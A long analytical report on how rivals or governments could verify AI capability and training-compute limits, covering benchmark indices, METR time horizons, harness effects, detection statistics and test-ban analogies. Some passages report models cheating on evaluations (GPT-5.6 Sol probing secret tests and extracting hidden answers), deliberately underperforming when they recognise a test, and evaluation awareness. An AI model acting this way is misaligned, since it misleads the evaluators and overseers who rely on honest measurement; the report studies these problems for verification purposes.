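A program fits the values for all models and benchmarks together. It can place the benchmarks on one scale by comparing the scores of models tested on several of them. If those models all do worse on one benchmark than on another, the first must be harder. Epoch AI gives a model an ECI only if it has scores on at least four benchmarks.

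Only differences between scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are meaningful. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, one point is equivalent to a little under a month of progress. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Claude Fable 5.1 two points behind Astra, a gap of less than two months. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Developers who wanted to cap capability would have to agree whether the cap applied to the general index or to particular skills. A highly specialised model can have a low ECI and still be very capable in its own field.

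On 4 November, Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model, which, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*, gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models. A Bayesian model assigns probabilities to the possible values of each unknown, such as an AI model's capability, and updates them as scores come in. It can therefore give the probability that an AI model exceeds a cap. Suppose the cap is 165 and an AI model's estimate is 166, with a 90% interval from 164 to 168. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that it exceeds the cap is about 79%, which is too low to justify an accusation. A direct comparison of two AI models can be more precise than their separate intervals suggest, because misjudging a benchmark's difficulty shifts both estimates in the same direction.

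The index is awkward as a legal limit. Epoch AI fits all the data jointly, so adding new models or benchmarks can change an old model's value. A model at 164.8 could cross a cap of 165 without being changed, so the parties would have to freeze one version of the index. Developers can also optimise for the benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers do so more aggressively. A top score also doesn't guarantee good work. In November, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the index. None of the six met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

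### METR's time horizons

METR measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks, which mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

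GPT-5's 50% horizon, the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time, is 2 hours 17 minutes, measured by how long the task takes people. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and has mixed results on the rest. A model can therefore complete some dangerous task that takes people far longer than its horizon, and a limit on average performance wouldn't prevent this.

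The comparison between two models also depends on the success rate one demands. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists horizons from METR's data file:

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

Opus 4.6 handles tasks 2.4 times as long as its predecessor could at 50% reliability, but only 1.4 times as long at 80%. If an agreement limited models to 8-hour tasks at 50% reliability, the central estimate for Opus 4.6 would be well over the limit, but the interval around that estimate would include values under it.

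With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found that the result depended mostly on how it treated cheating. Sol exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden methods more often than any public model METR had run in the same standard set-up. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon under three rules:

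| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

None of the rules is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, although a capability limit might be meant to cover the skill of breaking out of a test. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art partly on the long-term trend and partly on other scores OpenAI had shared.

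A rival would have less access to the model than METR did. OpenAI gave METR a version of Sol without the usual guardrails and access to the model's raw reasoning. In return, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. It also doesn't promise to test every important model.

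### Government tests of Chinese models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models to see how far they are behind American ones. In April 2026, it evaluated the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. CAISI ran the model on chips it rented and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that the set-up was correct. Like the ECI, CAISI's method estimates ability and difficulty together, but it estimates the difficulty of each question. CAISI had committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick those that made DeepSeek look bad.

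CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of about two months, level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Four of CAISI's benchmarks show where the disagreement comes from:

| Benchmark | Questions | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | public | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | public | 79% | 74% |
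| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | not public | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (software) | not public | 60% | 44% |

The gap is small on the public questions and large on the hidden ones, as one would expect if V4 Pro had trained on material that resembled the public tests. But V4 Pro trailed by 14 points on a cybersecurity test that CAISI built from an existing platform's challenges, so the hidden tests may also measure skills it lacks.

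Other testers have reached different estimates of the gap. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that on cyber tasks, V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI's data show the gap widening, while Artificial Analysis' index shows it holding fairly steady, and adds that CAISI probably has a political agenda. All these lags are measured from release dates, so they don't include the time an American developer had the stronger model before selling it.

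In July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test of a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 had topped a popular coding leaderboard within hours of its launch. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known browser flaws into working attacks, it averaged 32.2%, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

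Kimi K3 did better in a simulated attack on a company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, there is a 59% chance that five attempts would all fail, and a tester who stopped there might conclude that it couldn't do the task at all. The institutes allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, so this kind of test is expensive to repeat.

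### How the set-up changes the score

To test a model on a long task, a tester needs a harness, the software that passes information to the model, carries out its actions and keeps track of earlier steps. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, shows how much the harness matters. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two of them. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

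| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If an agreement had capped models at 50% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would have been clearly over the cap in five of these ten runs, less clearly over it in two, and under it in three. The best result with the weaker Standard set-up cost about $26,000, while the best with the Provider Adapter set-up cost about $19,000.

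Comparing scores across the two harnesses makes progress look larger than it is. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but Sol would also have scored higher with OpenAI's features. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the same two features had tripled Sol's score.

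A rival that wants to know how far ahead a competitor is should run both models in the same harness. For checking whether a model exceeds an agreed capability limit, the higher of its scores in different harnesses matters more, because customers can use the features that produced it. The agreement would have to specify the harness, reasoning effort, token budget, number of attempts and treatment of cheating. Otherwise the accused developer could cite a set-up in which its model stayed under the limit, and the accuser could cite one in which it didn't.

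Smaller choices in how a test is run can also change the score. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs and suspects that different settings explain the gap. Some older models scored about 15% on the same multiple-choice test, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because they wrote their answers in the wrong format.

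### What the public version leaves out

An outsider can test only what a developer sells, and the strongest version may not be for general sale. Anyone with a paid subscription can use Claude Fable 5.2, a version of Mythos 5.2 with strong safeguards against misuse. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for access to Mythos. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing. Either company could refuse a competitor's application.

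Safeguards make a model's public version look weakest in the fields where a limit would matter most. In the Kimi K3 comparison, the institutes tested the American models with safeguards switched off. A rival testing the public versions would meet refusals and might score them as failures. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing, so on the same cyber test the American models' lead over Kimi K3 would look smaller than it is, or even reversed.

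Some services answer a sensitive request with a weaker model instead of refusing. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a benchmark of professional tasks. Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, but Fable's covers only 113, because the leaderboard dropped nine in which a fallback model had done some of the work. Those nine tasks are 7.4% of the test, so Fable's full score could vary by up to 7.4 points depending on how well it would have done on them, which is more than the lead OpenAI claims. The leaderboard could identify the affected tasks in this case, but if a developer didn't disclose the switch, an outsider would attribute the weaker model's answers to the stronger one.

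A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (December 2024), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiplication problems together with documentation about the test. The model got 99% right when the documentation gave it a reason to do well, and 34% when the documentation stated that a score above 50% would lead the developers to remove its arithmetic skills. The experiment shows that a model can hide most of an ability from a tester who sees only the score. It doesn't show how often models hold back in ordinary tests, because the researchers had planted the documentation.

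Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. OpenAI's system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Some of its scores on biological tests also fell slightly, and Mowshowitz worries that it may be underperforming on purpose. The fall could equally be noise or a side effect of training. A rival can reduce the risk by writing tests that look like ordinary customers' work, but then it can't compare the results with published scores. A developer close to a limit could also train its model to do worse on well-known benchmarks, and unfamiliar tasks would be the best check for that too.

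### Tests at their ceiling

Benchmarks also stop being useful once models master them. On the invented benchmark from earlier, which has a difficulty of 155, a model with an ECI of 150 would answer about 13 of 50 questions correctly, and a model at 155 would answer 25. Models at 175 and 180 would answer 49.1 and 49.7 on average. Both pairs are five points apart, a gap that corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon when the ECI launched, but the stronger pair's expected scores differ by less than one question. If the cap were 175, nobody could use this benchmark to tell whether a model had exceeded it.

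A perfect score can prove that a model broke a cap if the cap is far enough below 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on ExploitBench and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, so Astra would have broken a cap of 80%. But the test can't show whether a successor is slightly better than Astra or ten times as good. Stronger models could still score higher on ExploitGym, which tests the same kind of skill, since Willison lists 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for Sol.

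Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and some recent ones have saturated faster. Claude Opus 4.5 scored under 10% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in early 2026. By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, OpenAI claimed 98% for Astra. If an agreement had capped models at a level of ability just beyond this test, the test would have stopped being useful for measuring them against the cap within the year.

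METR's tasks have the same problem. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, and two of its three figures for Sol exceed that limit. Longer tasks would help, but someone has to write them and pay experts to complete them.

The parties could replace a saturated test without starting again. The ECI links old and new benchmarks through models tested on both. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated 14 models and found most of the new horizons fell within the old intervals. The parties would still need the harder test ready before anyone trained a model that could pass the old one. They would also have to keep its questions secret, since each developer would gain by training on them.

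### A floor on capability

A poor harness, too few attempts, refusals, a restricted version and deliberate underperformance all make a model look weaker than it is, while familiar questions and cheating make it look stronger. If the questions are new and someone has checked the model's work for cheating, a success shows that the model can do the task, whatever its developer claims. Testing a public model therefore gives a lower bound on the developer's capabilities.

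That floor is more precise than most estimates of training compute. Epoch AI gives o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, an ECI of 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7. At 14 points a year, the interval spans about two and a half months of progress. If ten times the training compute is worth about eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the interval spans a factor of 2 in compute, while Epoch AI's most confident compute estimates span a factor of 9. The ECI interval doesn't cover errors from the choice of harness or version, which can be large, as Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show.

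Testing is usually faster too, since it doesn't require waiting for a leak or guessing the number of training tokens. A full METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, but a lab with its own harness and questions could get a first result sooner.

A lower bound on capability that is above the cap is good evidence of a breach, but one below the cap doesn't clear the developer, as with lower bounds on size. Clearing the developer would require testing the strongest version of the model with its safeguards off and looking for signs that it was performing below its ability. American developers have already allowed government institutes to test models without their safeguards. An agreement could require every signatory to do the same, though this would cover only the models that a developer chose to hand over.

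## How large a breach must be before it shows

A limit on training compute is harder to check than a cap on capability because the rival can only estimate the compute used, with a wide margin of error. The rival must decide how far above the limit its estimate has to be before it makes an accusation. A lower threshold would catch more breaches but would also lead it to accuse more developers who had complied.

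A short calculation roughly illustrates how large a breach the rival could reliably catch. The result holds only if the rival knows how large its errors are, the errors follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) and aren't biased in one direction, and the developer isn't manipulating the evidence.

### The decision rule

Let C be the model's true training compute, L the limit and k the error factor. Because k describes a 90% interval, the estimate is above k × C in 5% of cases and below C / k in another 5%.

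If the rival alleges a breach only when its estimate exceeds k × L, it will wrongly accuse a developer exactly at the limit (C = L) 5% of the time.

To catch a breach 95% of the time, the rival needs the estimate to exceed k × L in 95% of cases. The estimate exceeds C / k in 95% of cases, so C / k must equal k × L, which gives

C = k² × L

Chemists use the same reasoning. NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination* describes how Lloyd Currie set it out in 1968 for measuring radioactivity. With a 5% risk each of a false alarm and a missed detection, a reading counts as a detection if it exceeds the background by more than 1.64 of the background's standard deviations, but a signal must be twice that strong, at 3.29 standard deviations, to be detected reliably. On a logarithmic scale, doubling a distance squares the factor it represents.

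For a limit of 1e26 FLOP, the error factors of Epoch AI's three confidence grades give:

| Error factor | Alarm level | Breach caught 95% of the time | Years of growth | Time on the largest data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3e26 | 9e26 (9 times the limit) | 1.4 | 18 days |
| 10 | 1e27 | 1e28 (100 times) | 2.9 | 6 months |
| 31 | 3.1e27 | 9.6e28 (about 1,000 times) | 4.3 | 5 years |

The growth column uses Epoch AI's finding that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020. If the parties set the limit at the size of today's largest runs, a ninefold breach would produce a model about 16 months before the industry would otherwise have reached it. The last column assumes 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic on SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre, which has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. With an error factor of 31, a rival could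 reliably catch only a breach large enough to occupy the whole data centre for five years, so in practice it could not rely on the estimate to catch any breach.

Smaller breaches still carry some risk for the developer. Under the same assumptions, the chance of an alarm is:

| True compute | Factor 3 | Factor 10 | Factor 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the limit | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 times the limit | 27% | 13% | 9% |
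| 5 times | 78% | 31% | 19% |
| 9 times | 95% | 47% | 28% |
| 100 times | over 99% | 95% | 71% |

A developer that trains at three times the limit would therefore face an even chance of an alarm, so an error factor of 3 doesn't make training at that scale safe. American officials encouraged a similar misreading over the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves and put the uncertainty at a factor of 2. In 1987, the Pentagon told the Senate that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, called this misleading. A 300-kiloton test had less than 1 chance in 40 of registering at 150 or below, and the chance that two in a row would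 both do so was about 1 in 1,600.

The study argued that random error deters cheating because the cheater can't predict whether it will raise or lower the rival's estimate. This argument is much weaker for AI models. The Soviet Union couldn't know in advance how a particular explosion would register on American instruments, but a developer can run public benchmarks and memorisation tests on its own model before release. If it knows the rival's method, it can roughly predict the rival's estimate, and withhold or alter the model if that estimate is too high.

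### Errors that compound

Most compute estimates combine several uncertain numbers. If their errors are independent, the logarithms of the error factors combine like the sides of a right triangle:

(ln k)² = (ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)²

If the estimates of active parameters and training tokens are each uncertain by a factor of 3, the estimate of training compute is uncertain by a factor of about 4.7. The combined factor is less than 9 because the two errors often partly cancel. Even so, the rival could reliably catch a breach only if training compute were at least 22 times the limit.

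A rival that starts from a memorisation test needs more steps. Li's revised method has an error factor of 3.2 for total parameters. If we assume error factors of 2.5 for the active share of parameters and 3 for the token count, the combined factor is 6.3, and a breach must be 40 times the limit before it shows.

Errors that aren't independent can make the compute estimate less accurate than independent errors would. If the rival guesses the token count by assuming 20 tokens per parameter, any error in model size enters the 6ND rule twice. A factor of 3 error in size becomes a factor of 9 error in compute, and a breach must then be 81 times the limit to show, even if the ratio of 20 is right.

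### Combining methods

Averaging several estimates of the same quantity reduces the error if the methods err independently. The Office of Technology Assessment gives an example in which each seismic method has an uncertainty factor of 2. Combining two methods reduces the factor to 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. If each method had a factor of 10, two would reduce it to 5.1 and three to 3.8. The smallest breach that could be reliably detected would then fall from 100 times the limit to 26 times with two methods and 14 times with three.

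A weak method adds little to a strong one. The best weighted average of an estimate uncertain by a factor of 3 and another uncertain by a factor of 10 is still uncertain by a factor of 2.7. Shared errors limit the gain further. If half the variance in the errors (their average squared size on the logarithmic scale) has a cause common to every method, averaging any number of methods uncertain by a factor of 10 is no more accurate than averaging two whose errors are independent.

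Many of the methods for studying a closed model share causes of error:

| Methods | Shared assumptions |
|---|---|
| Speed and price | How efficiently the developer's chips and software serve the model |
| Speed and response timing | The type of chip, and how much delay comes from the service |
| Obscure facts and famous texts | Closed models memorise like the open ones used for the fit, and post-training hasn't suppressed recall |
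| Any two size estimates converted to compute | The active share of the parameters and the number of training tokens |
| Benchmark scores and factual recall | Open reference models resemble closed ones |

Benchmark scores and chip counts have less in common, so they are better to combine. But published estimates may already mix the two. Epoch AI's procedure for estimating compute from benchmarks combines the result with anything known about the developer's computing resources. A rival who averaged such a figure with its own estimate of the developer's chip count would count some of the evidence twice.

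A second method can also expose a consistent bias, which averaging the results of a single method can't remove. The rock beneath the main Soviet test site transmitted seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, where American scientists had worked out how to convert wave size into yield. Soviet tests therefore looked larger than they were. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) describes how a different kind of wave, which the rock hardly affected, gave yields only a third to a quarter as large.

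The US government introduced a magnitude correction for Soviet tests in 1977, but Evernden and Marsh argue that it was less than half as large as it should have been. By their formula, a Soviet test with a seismic magnitude of 6.2 would have a yield of about 630 kilotons without a correction, 355 with the government's and 173 with theirs. The random error was small by comparison. Algorithmic progress similarly makes benchmark-based estimates of training compute too high.

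### Comparing models with one another

A rival can avoid some of these errors by estimating how many times more training compute a new model used than the same developer's previous one. If the developer serves both on the same chips, or has always had unusually clean data, the resulting errors affect both estimates and largely cancel in the ratio.

How much it helps to compare a new model with an older one depends on how much error the two compute estimates share. If each estimate is uncertain by a factor of 10 and 90% of the error variance is common to both, their ratio is uncertain by a factor of only 2.8. A rival that knows how much compute the older model took can then reliably detect a breach of about 8 times the limit, instead of 100 times. If only half the variance is common, the ratio is as uncertain as a direct estimate, and below half it is worse.

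Nobody has measured this share for the leading closed models, but there is some reason to think it is low. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in efficiency between models from the same developer, though many of those models were small. A change such as the introduction of reasoning training would also affect only the new model.

Comparing models that different companies released in the same month nearly removes another source of error, uncertainty about the general rate of algorithmic progress. The rival can include its own model, whose training compute it knows exactly. One company may still have better methods or data than the others, so a secret breakthrough would look like a larger training run. If several companies were breaking the limit, none of them would stand out.

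Calibration could make both comparisons more reliable. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that newer seismic methods could reduce the uncertainty in the yield of Soviet tests from a factor of 2 to about 1.5, and that explosions of known yield at the test site could reduce it to about 1.3. Signatories to a training limit could each let an auditor confirm the full training records of one released model. Rivals could then run all their tests on that model, measure each test's error and correct their estimates for its successors. The correction would become less reliable as the developer changed its methods.

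### Testing a declared figure

If the agreement requires developers to declare their training compute, the rival can test the declaration instead of estimating from nothing. Suppose a signatory declares a run of 1e26 FLOP that took 94 million H100-hours. In 16-bit arithmetic, this implies a utilisation of 30%, at the bottom of the usual range. If the hours are correct, the true total could hardly exceed 1.7e26 FLOP, because that would require 50% utilisation. Even after the rival confirmed the hours, a breach of up to 1.7 times the limit could therefore go undetected, compared with 9 times for a good estimate from outside.

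A developer could understate GPU-hours and training tokens together without creating a contradiction, as DeepSeek-V3's figures showed, so the rival would have to confirm the hours independently. Tests of the released model could expose a false parameter count, but the number of training tokens leaves much less evidence. A careful cheater would therefore declare the true model size and understate the tokens.

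*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, a way to check chip-hours. Data centres keep a registry of everything their chips do, and a verifier re-runs part of the declared work in a facility that both sides trust. The developer must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a breach.

Such checks could work even on a small sample. If re-running always exposes a false entry, a verifier who re-runs a random 5% of the registry has a 95% chance of catching a breach spread over 60 false entries. Scher and Thiergart warn that a facility trusted by both sides would be hard to achieve. They also say that most of the mechanisms they review need years of development, but that physical inspections can often substitute for the missing technology.

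### How many alarms would be right

With a 5% false-alarm rate, the share of accusations that are correct still depends on how common breaches are. Suppose developers release 200 models, of which 10 are in breach by k² times the limit and 190 are exactly at it. On average, the rival catches 9.5 of the breaches and raises 9.5 false alarms, so each accusation has a 50% chance of being correct.

The result changes a good deal with the assumptions. For an error factor of 3:

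| Assumption changed | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Breaches are only twice the limit | 22% |
| Compliant developers train at half the limit | 93% |
| Rival allows only 1% false alarms | 81% |
| A second, independent method must also raise the alarm | 95% |

The stricter rules make breaches harder to detect. To keep false alarms to 1%, the rival must set the alarm at 4.7 times the limit, which raises the smallest breach it can catch 95% of the time from 9 to 14 times the limit. If it requires two alarms, the rival misses about 10% of the large breaches instead of 5%.

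The rival can also consider whether the developer had enough chips for a breach and what it stood to gain. The Office of Technology Assessment compares this to finding marks on a frozen river that nobody is allowed to cross. The marks are more likely to be footprints if the ice could bear a person and there was something worth having on the other side.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of models assessed. If 20 models are exactly at the limit, a rival with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 64% chance of wrongly accusing at least one. In the study's similar calculation for nuclear tests, which uses a factor-of-2 uncertainty, 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons have a 92% chance of producing at least one reading of 225 kilotons or more.

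These rates don't account for mistakes in the method itself. If an agreement had capped models at 3 trillion parameters, an error factor of 3 would have put the alarm level at 9 trillion. Li's April estimate of 9.7 trillion for GPT-5.5 would have exceeded that level, but the corrected replication gave 1.5 trillion, half the cap.

### What a false accusation costs

The test ban shows how doubtful accusations can harm an agreement. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests after 1974 had central yield estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit, and statistical studies concluded that the Soviet Union was complying. The Reagan administration nevertheless told Congress in 1987 that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation".

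The choice of correction was politically disputed. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, presented the 1977 correction as a way for the Carter administration to avoid challenging Moscow, since it made tests of about 300 kilotons count as compliant. A correction for a rival's algorithmic progress could meet the same suspicion, because the right rate is uncertain and the rate chosen can determine whether a developer appears to be in breach.

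The Senate declined to approve the treaty, partly because of doubts about measuring Soviet tests. The two countries were to exchange geological data and test yields once the treaty was ratified, so the Senate's decision also delayed information that could have reduced those doubts. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured one of the other's explosions on site, and the results supported the seismologists' earlier corrections. The treaty came into force in 1990, 16 years after it was signed.

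A false accusation against an AI developer could do similar damage. The accused would have to open its training records to competitors or remain under suspicion, and other signatories might start preparing to exceed the limit. Developers might also train well below the limit to avoid looking guilty, which would make the agreement more restrictive in practice than its text suggests.

The parties could reduce the risk by agreeing on the method, error factor and alarm level before anyone is under suspicion. During the test-ban dispute, Washington tightened its standard from the error factor of 2 it had accepted in 1974 to 1.3. Many people attributed the change to the arrival of an on-site measuring system that could achieve 1.3.

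Van der Vink and Paine describe the treaty's "whoops" clause, which tolerated one or two slight, unintended breaches a year and let either side ask for consultations about them. Under a training limit, an estimate between L and k × L could likewise lead to confidential questions, with a public accusation reserved for estimates that exceed the alarm level and are confirmed by a second method.

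## How long detection takes after a breach

A rival can compare an estimate with an alarm level only once it has something to estimate from, and by then the breach may be months old. Several things happen between a breach and a response:

1. The training run passes the limit.
2. Training ends.
3. The developer's staff start using the model.
4. The developer releases it.
5. Outsiders measure it.
6. They agree on an estimate.
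7. A rival acts.

The detection delay is the time from when a training run passes the limit, which is the start of the breach (step 1), to when a rival has evidence strong enough to act on (step 6). Suppose a run lasts 90 days at a steady pace and ends at nine times the limit, the smallest breach that an estimate with an error factor of 3 would reliably catch. The run passes the limit on day 10, so the remaining 80 days of training count towards the delay.

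The developer controls how long every step up to the release takes. After that, outsiders can measure the model and agree on the result faster if they have prepared their tests, budget and alarm level. They can start before the release if the developer gives them access, but a developer hiding a breach would probably refuse or hand over a weaker model. Without the developer's consent, they would need a leak or evidence from its data centres to learn anything before the release.

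### Claude Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos models have an unusually well-documented history:

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic opens an early version to its staff | 0 |
| March | METR measures an early version | |
| 26 March | Fortune reports the exposed draft | 30 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and gives selected partners access | 42 |
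| April | The UK's AI Security Institute publishes its cyber tests | |
| 8 May | METR publishes a time horizon | 73 |
| 13 May | The institute reports on a newer version | 78 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases a Mythos-class model to the public | 105 |

The February date comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. Early signs in training suggested the model would be very capable, so Anthropic spent 24 hours checking that it wouldn't damage internal systems before opening it to staff. Anthropic does not appear to have published the start and end dates of training. According to the draft Nolan described, training was complete, so it had ended by March 26. Staff had been using an early version for a month by then, and the last part of training may have overlapped with internal use.

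Outsiders first learned of Mythos through an accidental leak. Without it, they would probably not have known about the model until the April announcement, six weeks after internal use began. Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the risks of its models, but the most capable model in the last report before April was Claude Opus 4.6.

The early test results depended on Anthropic giving Mythos to several outside groups, including government organisations, before the announcement. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A competitor without access could not have run that test in April.

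METR published its figure more than five weeks after its March measurement. The roughly 1,000 runs in its evaluation should in theory take about a day, but the software breaks, some tasks need fixing, and reviewers have to check suspicious runs for cheating. METR also waits to publish until the model is public and METR is confident in its estimate.

A month earlier, on 7 April, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, by an outsider (Donahue, 2026), predicted a 50% time horizon of about 16 hours. Donahue compared 19 models' general capability scores with their METR horizons and used the relationship to convert Mythos's score into a horizon. METR's figure was "at least 16 hours", at the edge of what its tasks can measure. This lower bound is compatible with his prediction but doesn't confirm it. The prediction also relied on existing scores for Mythos, which on the day of the announcement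 probably came from Anthropic.

Mythos was still changing while outsiders measured it. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version completed the same simulated attack in six of ten attempts. If the two versions were equally capable, the newer one would do at least this much better by chance about one time in five, so this result alone is weak evidence of improvement. But in three of ten attempts, the newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before.

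These updates matter for a training limit because a developer can keep training a model after announcing it. A model that was within the limit in April could exceed it in May under the same name. An estimate of training compute from April would then no longer apply, and outsiders would have to repeat their measurements.

Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale. In June, it released a new model, whose public version, Claude Fable 5, had extra safeguards. A rival with ordinary customer access therefore had to wait 105 days from the start of internal use to test a model of this class, and could then test only the public version.

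### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went from first warning to public measurement more quickly:

| Date (2026) | Event | Days from release |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities | −27 |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins the release, and ARC Prize publishes scores | 0 |
| About 10 September | Forum researchers estimate a time horizon without written reasoning | 7 |
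| 16 September | Epoch AI publishes an index score | 13 |
| Later | Epoch AI adds response-time measurements | |

OpenAI does not appear to have said when it trained Astra. Reuters reported in August that the company had paused internal Astra work that did not meet stronger security controls, so some staff must already have been working with the model. Internal use therefore began at least 27 days before release, but outsiders can't tell how much earlier.

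ARC Prize could publish on release day because it had tested Astra beforehand. Rivals had no such early access. OpenAI first gave the model to a limited set of organisations and promised paying ChatGPT users access over the following days.

Outsiders produced the forum estimate in about a week. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gave the model tasks to answer without writing out its reasoning. It put Astra's 50% time horizon under these conditions between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra had nearly mastered the tasks, so they were too easy to measure its ability precisely. The same researchers had earlier used data up to April 2026 to forecast that models would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade, but Astra was probably near that level within five months.

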